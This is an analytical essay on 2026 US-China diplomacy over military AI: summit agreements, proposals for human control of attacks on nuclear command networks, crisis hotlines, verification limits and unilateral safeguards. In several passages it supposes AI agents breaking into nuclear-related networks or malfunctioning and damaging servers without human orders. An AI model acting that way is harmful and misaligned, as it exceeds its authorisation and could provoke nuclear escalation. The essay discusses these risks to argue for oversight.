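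Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced clearer texts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both announce a bilateral channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by or in November. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", while China's English text calls it AI. China's text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither text gives the channel a starting date or defines an incident. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what information each side would share.

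Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump himself spoke more vaguely of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). Neither government has published a text containing the understanding Bessent described.

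| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | In officials' remarks or one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | An official AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | A memorandum on military crisis communication, still to be concluded (China) |
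| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on humans in military decisions | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent); AI under human control (Xinhua) |

Bessent's wording also changed during one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI agent that entered a missile unit's network to copy files might break the first rule but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

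### What Sisson and Jiang propose

More detailed ideas have come from outside government. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue of unofficial talks between experts and former officials. In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

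Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command networks (NC3) or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times.

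If an American AI agent found a way into a server that Chinese nuclear forces use, Sisson's rule would require it to stop there until a person ordered an attack. If it malfunctioned and damaged the server anyway, the two governments could use the hotline after China discovered the damage and before it responded. The same rule would stop China's automated defenses from hitting an American nuclear or other critical network in return without a Chinese officer's approval. The governments would need to agree on a shared definition before the crisis, so that they had built their systems to the same standard.

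Under the proposals, a president could still order an attack on the other country's NC3, and the victim would have as much reason to fear it as an accidental one. In a response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, goes further and suggests that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. But that promise might not cover spying, which the victim could mistake for the start of an attack.

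### What counts as human control

An officer who had to approve 100 targets an hour would have 36 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but not to check the evidence. The two governments might disagree about whether this counts as human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who contributed to the same discussion as Sisson, warns that the human role in many such systems is only formal approval or symbolic oversight.

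The official terms don't help much. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), Chinese experts have begun to explain what they mean by "meaningful human control", but American experts don't use the term. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have been writing a glossary of AI terms. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they discussed the first six, including "autonomy" and "lethality", and chose to compare their definitions rather than agree on common ones. That was probably sensible, because a vague shared definition could hide their disagreement until a crisis.

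The nuclear pledge has the same weakness. Participants at a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions but had not agreed on what this means in practice. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, found official policies on AI in nuclear forces so unclear that it relied heavily on technical journals, news and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States.

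### Why hotlines go unanswered

The two militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China doesn't always answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defense ministry refused a call from the American defense secretary. In April 2001, before the link existed, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

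Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own. Chinese officials have also suspected that crisis hotlines encourage American ships and planes to operate near China by making it safer. A new hotline wouldn't solve either problem. The delay would be much more dangerous in an AI incident that unfolds in minutes than it was with a balloon.

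Washington and Moscow have done somewhat better. They set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 2013 they agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centers for messages about cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used this channel in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. But the two governments had spent decades in arms control talks, and Russian leaders had accepted that such channels served their interests.

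China could make a hotline more useful without giving its officers much power. Jiang suggests that a government might describe an unusual operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Xi could let a duty officer say immediately that an operation is under investigation, since that admits nothing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with emergency contact points in particular agencies. She notes that most people who understand frontier models work for companies and universities, while the government has the authority to manage a crisis, so the contact points would need quick access to engineers. Kahl would add agreed ways to verify texts and voices, in case someone uses AI to fake a call.

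The other side also needs a reason to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials think an attack is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and expect Washington to claim an accident after 90 percent of accidents and 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The claim should raise their confidence that it was an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. But suppose Washington also shuts the agent down and reveals how it got in, which they would expect after 90 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. Their confidence should then rise to 90 percent. Governments would get more from a hotline if they agreed in advance on what evidence should accompany a claim that an attack was accidental.

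### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could count weapons. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's bases, and satellites can see a missile silo during the years it takes to build. But an AI model is a file that an engineer can copy in a few minutes. A rule that requires a person to approve an attack may be a few lines of code, which a government could remove within hours of showing it to inspectors.

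Unlike a missile, a cyberweapon can also become useless once inspectors have seen it. Many cyberweapons depend on a flaw that the target hasn't noticed, so a government that disclosed the weapon would be telling its rival what to repair.

The same AI can also serve civilian and military purposes. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem": hacking software may sit on civilian as well as military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much the same from the outside as one that doesn't. An inspector would need very deep access to tell the difference, and a government might reasonably fear the inspector would use it to spy.

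The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control agreements are hardest to design when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more secrets when the technology is widespread. Military AI meets both conditions to an unusual degree.

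### What the two governments could check

Large data centers are much easier to monitor, because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Outsiders can learn a lot this way without permission. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a chatbot or a hacking agent.

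They would also miss most of the hardware that runs agents after training. Hardware equivalent to 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw about two megawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's site, and would be easy to hide in an ordinary data center. A limit on the largest sites could slow the training of the next frontier model, but it would do little to stop a government from running many copies of a model it already had.

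Inspectors could also count chips, using factory records, customs data and site visits. They would struggle to find smuggled chips, and a company can rent chips in another country and use them remotely. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on this remote use in November 2026.

| What a government might promise | How its rival could check | What the rival could miss |
|---|---|---|
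| Not to build data centers above a certain size | Satellite images and power use | What the chips are doing, and smaller sites |
| To limit its stock of AI chips | Factory and customs records, visits | Smuggled and rented chips |
| To announce exercises with drone swarms | Satellites, ships and radar | How much freedom the software has |
| To report AI incidents | Comparison with intrusions it finds itself | Incidents it never notices |
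| To have humans approve cyberattacks | Almost nothing before an attack | Most violations |

Incident reports are useful partly because the victim can sometimes check them. Suppose the United States finds and correctly traces 30 percent of the accidents that Chinese agents cause in its networks. If China concealed ten such accidents, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of hiding all ten, assuming that each discovery is independent. But a government that discovers a concealed intrusion may not believe it was an accident, so the channel would have to encourage early reports, even incomplete ones.

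Kahl therefore recommends what he calls "no-regrets" steps, which don't depend on complete verification. The two countries could write a common list of types of AI failure, exchange documents, but not code, on how they test military AI, and announce AI-enabled exercises in advance. They could also promise that a person will authorize any use of weapons when their ships and planes meet in peacetime. Neither side could check whether the other's software required this authorization, but a shared rule would make a violation harder to excuse.

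### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed an "AI cartel", in which the leading AI powers would cooperate to control who else gets the most dangerous capabilities. Like sellers in a cartel who restrict supply together, the United States and China could both withhold certain models, chips or technical help from other states and from criminals, while still competing with each other.

The closest precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of nuclear weapons to use against each other, but they worked together on the treaty because neither wanted many more countries to have them. American and Chinese interests overlap in a similar way today. R. David Edelman, speaking with Hass on Brookings' podcast, says both countries worry that nonstate actors could use AI for hacking or biological weapons. Yeni Şafak's *China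 calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has mentioned the same threats, along with AI agents that nobody can control, as possible subjects for the new dialogue.

Parts of a cartel would be easier to check than a limit on military AI. If a company in either country released a forbidden model for anyone to download, the release would be public knowledge within hours, but secret sales to an ally would be harder to detect.

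China would have to give up more, though. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all Chinese models are open source and that China uses them to spread its technology at home and abroad. China would probably see a request to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its companies. It also calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which would be hard to reconcile with a two-country arrangement. A cartel could usefully reduce the number of outsiders able to stage a false-flag attack, but it would do nothing directly about the main problem, which is that the United States or China might attack the other's nuclear networks.

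### Why both governments hold back

The American government fears losing its lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent argued in November that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Frudd also reports that Trump was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

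This is a good argument against sharing models, but it applies only weakly to answering a telephone or keeping software out of nuclear networks, because Washington can do both without telling Beijing how its best models work.

Beijing suspects that safety talks could become another way to preserve American dominance. According to The Next Web, it wanted to use the September summit to reopen the question of chip export controls, while Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks. Xiao argues that new sanctions just before a meeting would damage the talks. But she criticizes her own government for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the subjects.

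China is even more cautious where nuclear weapons are involved. It has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and has long argued that they should make deep cuts before asking it to accept limits. Secrecy also matters more to a smaller force. If inspectors learned how China's missile units communicate, they might help the United States find the few dozen weapons that China would need for retaliation. Even talks that would set no limits can stop over unrelated disputes. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

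The two bureaucracies are also badly matched. According to The Straits Times, AI is formally part of the work of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while in the United States the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it. This mismatch makes another meeting like the one in Geneva more likely.

American experts disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should be regular exchanges of technical advice without bargaining, because the two sides don't trust each other enough for more. They are probably right about most of the agenda. But the two governments need a few rules for emergencies now, such as what a duty officer should do when a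 nuclear network fails, and they won't get those rules by exchanging advice on testing models.

### What each country can do alone

Some of the most useful measures don't require trust, because a country benefits even if its rival does nothing. Either government could adopt Sisson's rule now. An American president would have good reason to stop software from attacking Chinese NC3 without permission, whatever China's software does, since the president would have to deal with the consequences. The rule would sacrifice some speed in a cyberwar, but that seems minor compared with the risk of an accidental attack on nuclear forces.

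Each country can also separate its nuclear networks from its conventional ones. Sun objects that separation may be impractical or even counterproductive, because many missiles, bombers and satellites serve both purposes. He would rather improve how governments assess an incident as it happens. His objection is strong for China's DF-26, since replacing a missile that can carry either kind of warhead would be expensive and would reduce China's flexibility somewhat. It is weaker for computer networks and new satellites, because engineers can often separate nuclear from conventional functions when they replace old systems. Separation also helps Sun's approach, because officials can assess an intrusion more calmly if the network carries no nuclear orders.

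A government can keep secure logs of everything its military AI agents do, so that it has evidence to offer after an accident. It can test whether its isolated networks really are isolated, and decide before a crisis who may answer the phone. China can protect its ability to retaliate by digging tunnels, and the United States can make its AI industry harder to disrupt, as the AGI Rideout strategy recommends. China might be suspicious of some American measures, particularly if they came with new missile defenses. Backup radios and a rule against unsupervised attacks on nuclear networks should worry China much less, because neither would help the United States strike first.
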